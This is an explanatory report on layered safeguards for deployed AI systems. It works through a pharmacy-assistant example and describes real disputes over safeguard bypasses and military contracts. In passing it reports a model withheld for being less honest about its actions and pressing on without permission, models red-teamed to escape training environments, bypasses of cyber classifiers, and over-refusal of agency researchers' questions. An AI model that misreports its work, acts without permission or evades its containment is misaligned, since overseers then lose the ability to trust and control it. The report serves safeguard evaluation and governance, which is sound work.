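Self-assessment is an extreme case, since the model that answered also judges the answer. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt which has misled the model once may also mislead its review, whereas a separate small classifier is at least isolated from that prompt. This is a sound reason to limit reliance on self-assessment, but not to abandon it. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so its failures don't fully overlap with those of the other methods.

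An ordinary setting can also be a shared cause of failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic for roughly 50,000 contractors. Without those logs, nobody could find the flagged exchanges later except by going back to the raw transcripts. In the terms of the model, β was 1 for this traffic. A better classifier would have made no difference. Hourly tests of each route, using a harmless message that should always trigger both a block and a log entry, would have exposed the problem quickly.

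The pharmacy's most useful second layer is a different kind of check, such as the dispensing system's limit on tablets, which doesn't depend on a language model. But the limit and the assistant both rely on the same patient record, so if someone has merged the records of two patients named Jan Kowalski, both layers will work from the wrong prescription.

### Breakdowns and delays

A filter that is unavailable 0.1% of the time leaves about 1,000 exchanges a day unchecked. If the system fails open, it lets through an extra dangerous exchange roughly every hundred days, while the working filter already misses one a day. Failing open therefore adds little risk if breakdowns happen at random, but someone who can overload the filter can choose when it fails.

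If the system fails closed, 1,000 customers a day get no answer. Sending them all to pharmacists would take 83 hours, twice the normal review load. A one-hour outage would affect about 42,000 exchanges. During an outage, the chain could instead run a reduced service in which the assistant gives only replies that a pharmacist approved in advance, shows the emergency number, and holds all sedative refills. Other refills could continue, because the dispensing system still checks them.

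A very slow filter is in practice broken, so the software needs a time limit after which it treats the check as failed. SE-ML recommends such limits on every call to a model, a cap on retries, and longer pauses between them. It also recommends a "circuit breaker", which stops sending calls when too many fail. Without these measures, thousands of repeated requests can keep a failing filter from recovering.

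Human review also adds delay. The 42 hours of daily review is a minimum, because alarms arrive unevenly. On average 21 arrive each hour, and one pharmacist can handle 12. With two pharmacists on duty around the clock, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 18 minutes before anyone opens an alarm. With three, the wait falls to under a minute and a half, but the chain would be paying for 72 hours a day to do 42 hours of work. Since customers probably write more in the evening than at 4 a.m., it should schedule more staff then. The second stage described above also helps, because a single pharmacist could read its 34 daily alarms with an average wait of under a minute and do other work in between.

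### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, or stop responding. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms that the team checked, about 89% were false.

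Software that warns doctors about prescriptions is closer to the pharmacy's case. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed many alerts may not read the next one carefully.

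People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Pharmacists reading messages might do better, but with only one filter, 1.8% of the alarms they read would be real. If they also missed 30%, they would recognise about six of the nine dangerous exchanges that the filter had caught, and the chain's recall would be 63%, not 90%.

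This is another reason to add a second stage, which raises the share of alarms that are real to a quarter. The chain should also stop sending alarms that nobody needs to act on, and let pharmacists mark an alarm as useless so that engineers can fix its cause. It can measure how much its reviewers miss by adding a few invented but realistic dangerous messages to the queue each day, after telling staff that it will. Five a day would take 25 minutes to review. If pharmacists miss more of them late in a shift, the chain should shorten the shifts.

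## Testing the safeguards and judging reported failures

The invented messages in the queue test the pharmacists, but the chain also has to test whether its filters, limits and stop commands work, preferably before customers depend on them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a five-step process that starts by turning a policy into a requirement. If the chain's policy forbids customers to collect sedatives for resale, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent this. The requirement should also state who might try it and what the chain assumes about them, for example that they have one genuine prescription and no help from staff.

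The remaining steps are to list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on them. AISI wrote the guide for frontier model developers worried about misuse, but the chain can follow the same steps for honest mistakes, such as the wrong dose that put the father in hospital.

### From a single filter to the whole system

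The chain should first test each component alone, because this is cheap and makes faults easy to trace. Suppose the new dose filter catches 90 of 100 dangerous replies that pharmacists wrote to test it. Its true recall on such replies could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and the chain would need about 1,000 replies to narrow that range to 88% to 92%. Neither result applies to kinds of reply that the pharmacists didn't think of.

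Next, the chain connects the layers and sends the messages through the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that components that work correctly alone can still fail in combination. For example, if the filter returns scores from 0 to 1 but the surrounding software blocks only scores above 50, every message passes, and testing the filter alone would not reveal the mismatch. A combined test also shows how often two layers miss the same message, so the chain no longer has to guess what share of their failures has a common cause.

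AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that developers often can't test everything at once, and describes how to test components separately and combine the results. Someone then has to estimate how often components fail together, since separate tests don't measure that.

Test messages are never quite like customers' messages, so the chain should then run the new filter in shadow on live traffic, recording its verdicts without acting on them. This shows how many alarms to expect. It can also show which of two filters is better without much reading, because pharmacists need to read only the messages that only one filter flagged. Suppose that in a week the old filter flags 288 messages and the new one flags 310, with 250 flagged by both. That leaves 98 to read, of which 38 were flagged only by the old filter and 60 only by the new one. If 2 of the 38 and 8 of the 60 are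 dangerous, the new filter catches six more dangerous messages and raises 16 more false alarms.

The comparison leaves out dangerous messages that both filters missed. It also can't show how customers will behave once the new filter starts blocking their messages, when some will give up and others will rephrase until they get through. If the new filter flags a possible overdose during the trial, a pharmacist should act on it even though the filter is still being tested.

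### Expert attacks

Nobody has yet deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards, so the chain needs a red team, people who know how to attack such systems. Both sides should agree beforehand what counts as a success, what the attackers may know about the safeguards, how long they have, whether the chain may repair the filters in the meantime, and whom to tell about a bypass. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Models can also act as attackers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out of its training environment, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

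Testers can prove that a safeguard has a weakness by breaking it, but if they fail, they learn only how much effort wasn't enough. If they find bypasses at random and at a steady average rate, then after 300 hours without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is still about one every 100 hours (roughly 3 divided by the number of hours). At that rate, 5,000 customers who each spent two hours trying would find about 100. Assuming a steady rate can also make the safeguards look stronger than they are. One attack on Anthropic's newest weapons filter took 30 hours to develop, so a hundred testers working three hours each might well have missed it.

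AISI and its research partners add an "uplift model", which uses the effort a bypass takes to estimate how far the safeguards reduce the risk of real misuse. Suppose 100 people a year want to trick the assistant into releasing sedatives. If a bypass takes ten minutes, perhaps 80 of them persist, but if it takes 20 hours, perhaps five do. The red team can measure how long a bypass takes, but the numbers of people have to come from elsewhere, such as the chain's fraud records, and they affect the estimate just as much. AISI also wants developers to keep updating the estimate after launch, for instance by paying for reports of new bypasses, and to improve the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

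### Replays and repeat tests

The chain should also replay its own incidents, including the merged records of the two Jan Kowalskis and the daughter's question about three tablets, to check whether the current safeguards would catch them. Testers should vary the names, medicines and languages, or the engineers may build a filter that recognises only the original case. But because a recording can't react to the new safeguards, a replay doesn't show whether a live agent would try another route when blocked. It also doesn't test whether anyone answers the alarm.

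These results can go out of date if the cloud host replaces the model, the supplier retrains the filter, or someone at the chain edits the system prompt. A newer model isn't always better behaved. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest about what it had done and would press on with a task without asking permission. A chain that had tested its night agent with the older model would have had to test it again with the new one.

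AISI recommends regular retests even when the system hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods. The chain can rerun its fixed tests automatically after every change and save the more expensive expert attacks for major changes. It should also keep adding test cases, since engineers gradually tune a system to the tests they see most often.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

The chain's supplier runs the filter on its own servers, so the chain can't see whether the current version is the one it tested in the spring, or whether any filter is running at all. Secure hardware can use a procedure called remote attestation to provide evidence of what the servers are running.

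Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot access. When the filter loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in that area, a number that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chain sends a new random number, and the processor uses a secret key held in the chip to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old signed report as a new one. The chain checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it tested.

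This proves what the processor loaded, but not that a particular reply went through the filter. The filter therefore creates its own signing key inside the protected area, and the processor includes the matching public key in its report. The filter then signs every reply it passes, and the chain's app shows customers only signed replies. The fingerprint also has to cover the threshold and other settings, or somebody could set the threshold so high that the filter blocked nothing, without changing the fingerprint. The procedure also depends on the chip's defences, which researchers have broken more than once.

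Even flawless attestation doesn't show whether the filter works. A filter that catches 20% of dangerous messages produces as valid a signature as one that catches 95%. But attestation does make test results easier to rely on. If an independent laboratory has tested the version with a given fingerprint, the chain can check that its supplier is running that version. If the fingerprint changes, the filter needs to be tested again.

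### Safety cases

Someone in the chain still has to decide whether these results justify a launch. A safety case sets out the reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use it to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

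At the pharmacy, one claim might be that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers recommend more than the maximum daily dose. As evidence, pharmacists read 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found no such error. This leaves a gap, because 3,000 answers without an error support a limit of only about 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 hours of attack. The pharmacists could read another 27,000 answers, or the chain could accept the weaker claim or restrict the assistant to approved replies. Without a written claim, people might have thought 3,000 answers were enough.

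OpenAI wants to use safety cases during training, before deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and collect evidence about the model's behaviour. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases are still an aspiration, according to the post, because each level of capability brings new complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

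*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documentation covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote it then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect immediately.

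The dissent may be the most useful part, since people who write a safety case have every reason to find their own evidence convincing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. thezvi considers them a large improvement but doubts that even full compliance would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That is sensible, because otherwise a good sandbox would make a badly behaved model look safe. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that every model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's leaders still make the decision, although the guidelines call for auditors to have enough access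 to check the argument.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A safety case also needs a definition of failure. Anthropic and the US government had not agreed on one when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, an executive order had asked developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Then researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive.

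On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that in his letter Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

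The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* cites an official who said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blames Anthropic's response. The government had reportedly told the company that this release would be the first test case for the executive order, and officials felt that Anthropic did not take their concerns seriously. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

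A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

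Anthropic's tests contradict the officials on the technical question. Weaker models matched every result in Amazon's report, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit, so Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The company also objected to recalling a model over a narrow bypass, arguing that this standard would force frontier developers to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

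Anthropic and the officials meant different things by failure. The safeguard failed in the sense that Anthropic had set it to block such requests and it didn't. Anthropic instead considered what an attacker could gain beyond what other tools already offered, and by that measure the failure was minor. The officials were also judging the company's conduct, and the results from weaker models are irrelevant to that.

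Those results also leave part of the technical question open. They show that blocking Fable 5 would not have kept these findings from anyone with access to another model. Someone would have to try the technique on harder tasks to learn whether it works there too. Anthropic's post gives comparisons only for the tasks in Amazon's report, and the FOX Business article offers no evidence for the claim about full cyber abilities.

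The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the department that issued the order, has given the nearest thing to an independent judgement. Its researchers tested the original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's view of the original safeguards, but a published report from the Center would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

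Anthropic still trained the stricter classifier, accepting more false alarms on harmless coding. As with any replay test, the classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to one known technique and shows little about how it would handle a different one.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained suspended. That order makes sense because Mythos 5 relies on a short list of approved customers, while Fable 5 relies on classifiers that anyone can try to defeat. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his list of Anthropic's commitments, including addressing security risks, working with the government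 on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Nothing on the list defines how serious a bypass must be to justify another suspension.

The government's authority was also in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

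### Four criteria for a bypass

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic had started to draft a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
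| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass scores low on capability gain. Its breadth is harder to score, because Anthropic described access to one borderline behaviour and officials described something much wider. With these criteria, the two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have focused on how many other tasks the technique unlocks, which a laboratory can test.

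The scores can change quickly. Capability gain falls as other models improve, while a single post can make an obscure technique common knowledge within hours. Anthropic's post also gives no rule for combining the scores, so it isn't clear whether a powerful bypass known to three people is worse than a weak one known to everyone. The result may depend on who assigns the scores, since a developer benefits from scoring its own product low. The criteria also don't suit accidents. The advice that put the father in hospital would score nothing for capability gain, because he wasn't attacking anything.

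The version published on 30 June is a draft, not an agreed standard, and Anthropic expected to revise it as partners responded. In it, Anthropic commits to a specific response only for the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. In those cases, the company would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report possible bypasses, and promised government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, which would be a natural place to agree on a common scale.

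The pharmacy chain can set its own severity scale before launching the assistant. If it confirms that someone can get sedatives without a prescription, it might stop all sedative refills that night. It could wait until Monday to deal with a trick that only makes the assistant swear at customers.

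## Deciding who runs each layer and who may change it

Before launch, the chain should answer four questions about every layer: who sets the rule, who operates the software that enforces it, who can switch the layer off, and who can see the layer's logs. If the chain learns late on a Saturday that someone can get sedatives without a prescription, its severity scale helps only if the person on duty has the authority and the technical means to stop the refills. The filter may run on the supplier's servers and the model on the cloud host's, and the pharmacist on duty may have access to neither.

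Different parties may control different parts of a single layer. The chain might choose the filter's threshold while the supplier runs the classifier and keeps the scores, and any of the chain's engineers might be able to disconnect the filter by changing one line of code. If a dangerous reply reaches a customer, the chain may not know whether the filter failed to flag it or never received it. It also helps to separate control of a layer from control of its log. When Anthropic accidentally left its contractors' chats unfiltered, one setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic.

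### Four arrangements

The usual answers depend on how an organisation gets its model and its filters.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who operates the filters | Who can switch them off | Who sees the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, with additions by the customer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the customer for its own traffic |
| Model through a cloud host | The developer and host set limits, and the deployer adjusts settings within them | Mostly the host | The deployer for some filters, with the host's approval for others | The host and the deployer, each in part |
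| Bought-in guardrail | The deployer, using the supplier's categories | The supplier or the deployer | The deployer, by disconnecting it | Whoever the contract names |
| Open weights | The user | The user | The user | The user |

On a developer's own service, customers have little control over the main safeguards. A company that uses Claude Fable can decide what happens after a classifier flags something, but it must apply for Mythos through one of Anthropic's verification programmes to have a classifier removed. Anthropic can also tighten the filters without asking customers, as it did in July.

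Cloud hosts tend to let customers adjust some settings freely and others only with permission. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 2025, its filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence blocked anything rated medium or high severity by default. Any customer could make the filters stricter or loosen them to block only high-severity material. Customers had to apply to Microsoft for approval to turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it. Microsoft may have changed these terms since, so the chain should check them before signing.

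The self-harm filter shows why a responsible deployer might want an exception. If a customer writes that she has deliberately swallowed a whole packet of tablets, a filter that blocks her message leaves her without help. The chain would rather have the filter label the message so that she can be referred to a pharmacist. It could apply for the labelling mode, or it could keep the block and, without anyone's approval, program its own software to alert a pharmacist whenever the filter triggers.

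Microsoft also monitored traffic for patterns of abuse, and its staff could read flagged messages. In 2025, customers who handled sensitive data and posed a low risk of misuse could apply for an exemption from the related storage and human review. A pharmacy has a good privacy reason to apply, but it would lose an outside reviewer who might detect misuse that its own staff missed. It should therefore set up its own review first.

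The chain needs its own rule about who may change a filter's settings, because the host's approval rules don't protect the chain from its own staff. If anyone with administrator rights moves a filter from medium to high severity, the host will treat that as the customer's decision.

A deployer that buys in a guardrail can always disconnect it, but the supplier can change it by retraining. The chain's contract should require notice of each new version, time to test it, and access to the scores for the chain's own traffic. With open weights, the user alone answers all four questions. Outsiders can't remove a filter the chain relies on, but they also won't notice if it runs none. The developer can write limits into a licence but has no technical means of enforcing them.

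### When a contract depends on a filter

Contracts can give a deployer a financial reason to leave a filter on. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, introduced in 2023, Microsoft promises to defend customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. This indemnity applies only if the customer has used the required safeguards. As of 2025, a company that built its own application on Microsoft's hosted models had to leave on the filters that detect copyrighted material and attempts to manipulate the model, instruct the model in the system prompt to avoid infringement, and keep a record of its tests.

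Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy chain turns off the copyright filter for a week because it keeps flagging passages from medicine leaflets. Customers notice nothing, but if a publisher later sues over an answer from that week, the chain may have to pay for its own defence. To claim the indemnity for an answer from any other week, the chain would need to show which filters were on when the assistant wrote it. A dated record of every settings change and who made it could therefore save the chain legal costs.

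The incentive applies only to the harm the contract covers. The father who took three tablets has no copyright claim, so this indemnity gives the chain no reason to add a dose filter. The chain could negotiate a similar term with its filter supplier, under which the supplier shares the cost of a wrong dose if the chain has kept the dose filter on at an agreed threshold. A supplier might refuse or charge a lot, because wrong doses are harder to detect than copied text.

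### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

A contract can also limit what a customer does with a model. A major dispute over such limits involves the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began.

Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment on the Department's AI platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept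 the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

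### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department that same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

The contract passages OpenAI published are narrower than the red lines. They allow the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause doesn't forbid the system from directing it independently.

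The passage on intelligence work lists the laws that apply to private information and rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans. On 2 March the parties added that the Department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data it has bought. This closes an important gap, since governments can buy location records and similar data from companies. But the word "intentionally" leaves it unclear what happens when analysts looking for a foreign suspect also collect Americans' data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

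OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But in the published passages, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, so "applicable law" could also mean the law at the time of use. The full contract may settle the point.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, so the Department can't install them on hardware in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI operates the "safety stack", its collection of filters and other safeguards, and can update the classifiers in it. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract, though it doesn't expect that to happen.

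### What a supplier can see and refuse

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may see little of how its models are used in classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a monitor in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but that Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company couldn't read the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its two remaining limits were only contractual. This supports OpenAI's complaint that other laboratories relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

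Two of the four questions have better answers under OpenAI's arrangement, because the supplier operates the filters and can change them. The answer on logs is incomplete. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but it hasn't explained which requests its cleared staff can read, how many they review, or whether they can stop a request.

Those details matter because a filter that checks only text would struggle to apply these rules. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a list of phone numbers to names and addresses. Whether that is domestic surveillance depends on whose numbers they are, how the Department obtained them and what it wants them for, and the request may not include any of this. A cleared researcher might find out by asking the analyst, but could not tell from a score alone.

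Keeping the models in the cloud is a stronger safeguard against autonomous weapons than against surveillance. It prevents the Department from loading a model onto a drone that must work without a connection. OpenAI concludes that its system can't power fully autonomous weapons, but this assumes that such a weapon must carry its own model. A weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a server, so the classifiers and the contract must still cover that case.

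Amodei was harsher, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published in March. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion isn't neutral, but outsiders can't refute it without knowing more about the logs and classifiers.

It is also unclear who prevails when a classifier blocks a request that the Department considers lawful. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, while the contract permits all lawful purposes. Ending the contract is a drastic remedy for a single disputed request, and a supplier might tolerate a small breach to avoid cutting off a customer during a military operation.

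In September, journalists obtained records showing that the Department had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). That contract may not be the February agreement. Military analysts often have legitimate questions about weapons that a public chatbot would decline, so a request for few refusals isn't sinister in itself. But it shows that a customer can weaken a safeguard by asking for better service, without asking the supplier to remove it.

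### The worry about a private veto

Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a calmer version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government whose decisions they dislike but have no such power over a company's board.

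The government's best evidence is Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Waiting for a supplier to answer the phone during an operation could lead to deaths. But Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a use it disliked, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

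OpenAI appears to have more technical power to refuse than Anthropic did, because it runs the classifiers. So technical control can't be the whole reason officials accepted one company and excluded the other. The contractual limits probably mattered more. OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law, while Anthropic insisted on two that would apply even to lawful uses.

The courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation broke the procurement statute Hegseth had cited and punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had also designated the company under a second, broader statute, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main parts of the opinion. Anthropic had argued that it has no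 back door into deployed models. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use old versions forever. The majority also held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under the statute.

Refusals caused by safeguards meant for the public also became evidence that the company was a security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges found the Department's worry reasonable partly because Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

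Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to exclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court's reasoning might also apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

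OpenAI has since put more emphasis on public decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the company restated its three limits, backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and said companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Legislation would address both worries better than a contract, because it would bind the Department and every supplier, and voters could change it.

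Until then, buyers and suppliers can reduce the conflict by agreeing on a procedure. The supplier should tell the buyer when it blocks a request and under which rule, and both should know who hears an appeal and how quickly. The buyer should also keep a tested replacement ready. A hospital would need the same arrangements if its supplier suddenly forbade a lawful question about treatment.

### A responsibility table for the pharmacy

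The pharmacy chain has to make similar decisions on a smaller scale. It could structure them with the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, which Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) present in *LAAF* and base on a review of 122 studies. The framework's four layers are the model and its origins, the application and its guardrails, human oversight, and governance and redress. In every layer, someone should be able to reconstruct each important decision, trace it to a named person, and keep monitoring the system after launch.

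The table below applies the framework to the chain. The job titles are invented, and the chain would name a person and a deputy for each.

| Layer | What it covers | Owner at the chain | Who operates it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented model | Head of digital services | Developer and cloud host | The host gives 30 days' notice, and the chain reruns its tests before switching |
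| Application | System prompt and account checks | Product manager | The chain's engineers | A second engineer reviews each change, and the team keeps the old version ready |
| Application | Input and output filters | Medication safety pharmacist | Filter supplier and cloud host | New versions run in shadow first, and the chief pharmacist signs any threshold change with a written reason |
| Application | Refill limits | Chief pharmacist | Dispensing system team | The duty pharmacist may lower a limit alone, but raising one takes two signatures |
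| Application | The night agent's permissions and monitor | Head of security | Security team | The agent can propose a change but not make it, and two people must approve it |
| Oversight | Alarm review, refill approvals and the stop command | Pharmacy operations manager | Pharmacists on duty | Any duty pharmacist may stop the system, but only the chief pharmacist may restart it |
| Governance | Logs, incidents and complaints | A named director | Compliance team | The board approves changes and checks that staff have completed repairs |

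Most of these procedures make a rule easy to tighten and slow to loosen. That is sensible for refill limits but risky for conversation filters, where blocking more can also cut off people asking for help. In the table, duty pharmacists can therefore stop the assistant but cannot change thresholds. When they stop it, customers should get the same reduced service as during a filter outage.

The chain needs an owner for the model even though it can't change the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues hold the model's provider accountable for that layer, but note that a deployer has no authority over the provider. They think accountability most often fails at this boundary. The chain can choose another model, rely on whatever duties the law imposes, or negotiate terms such as the 30 days' notice. A large host may not agree to that notice for a small chain. In that case, the head of digital services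 should rerun the tests on a schedule and compare the results.

Under the framework, the chain also records which threshold it chose and why. The chief pharmacist can later use that record to explain to the father why the chain raised the threshold, or admit that raising it was wrong.

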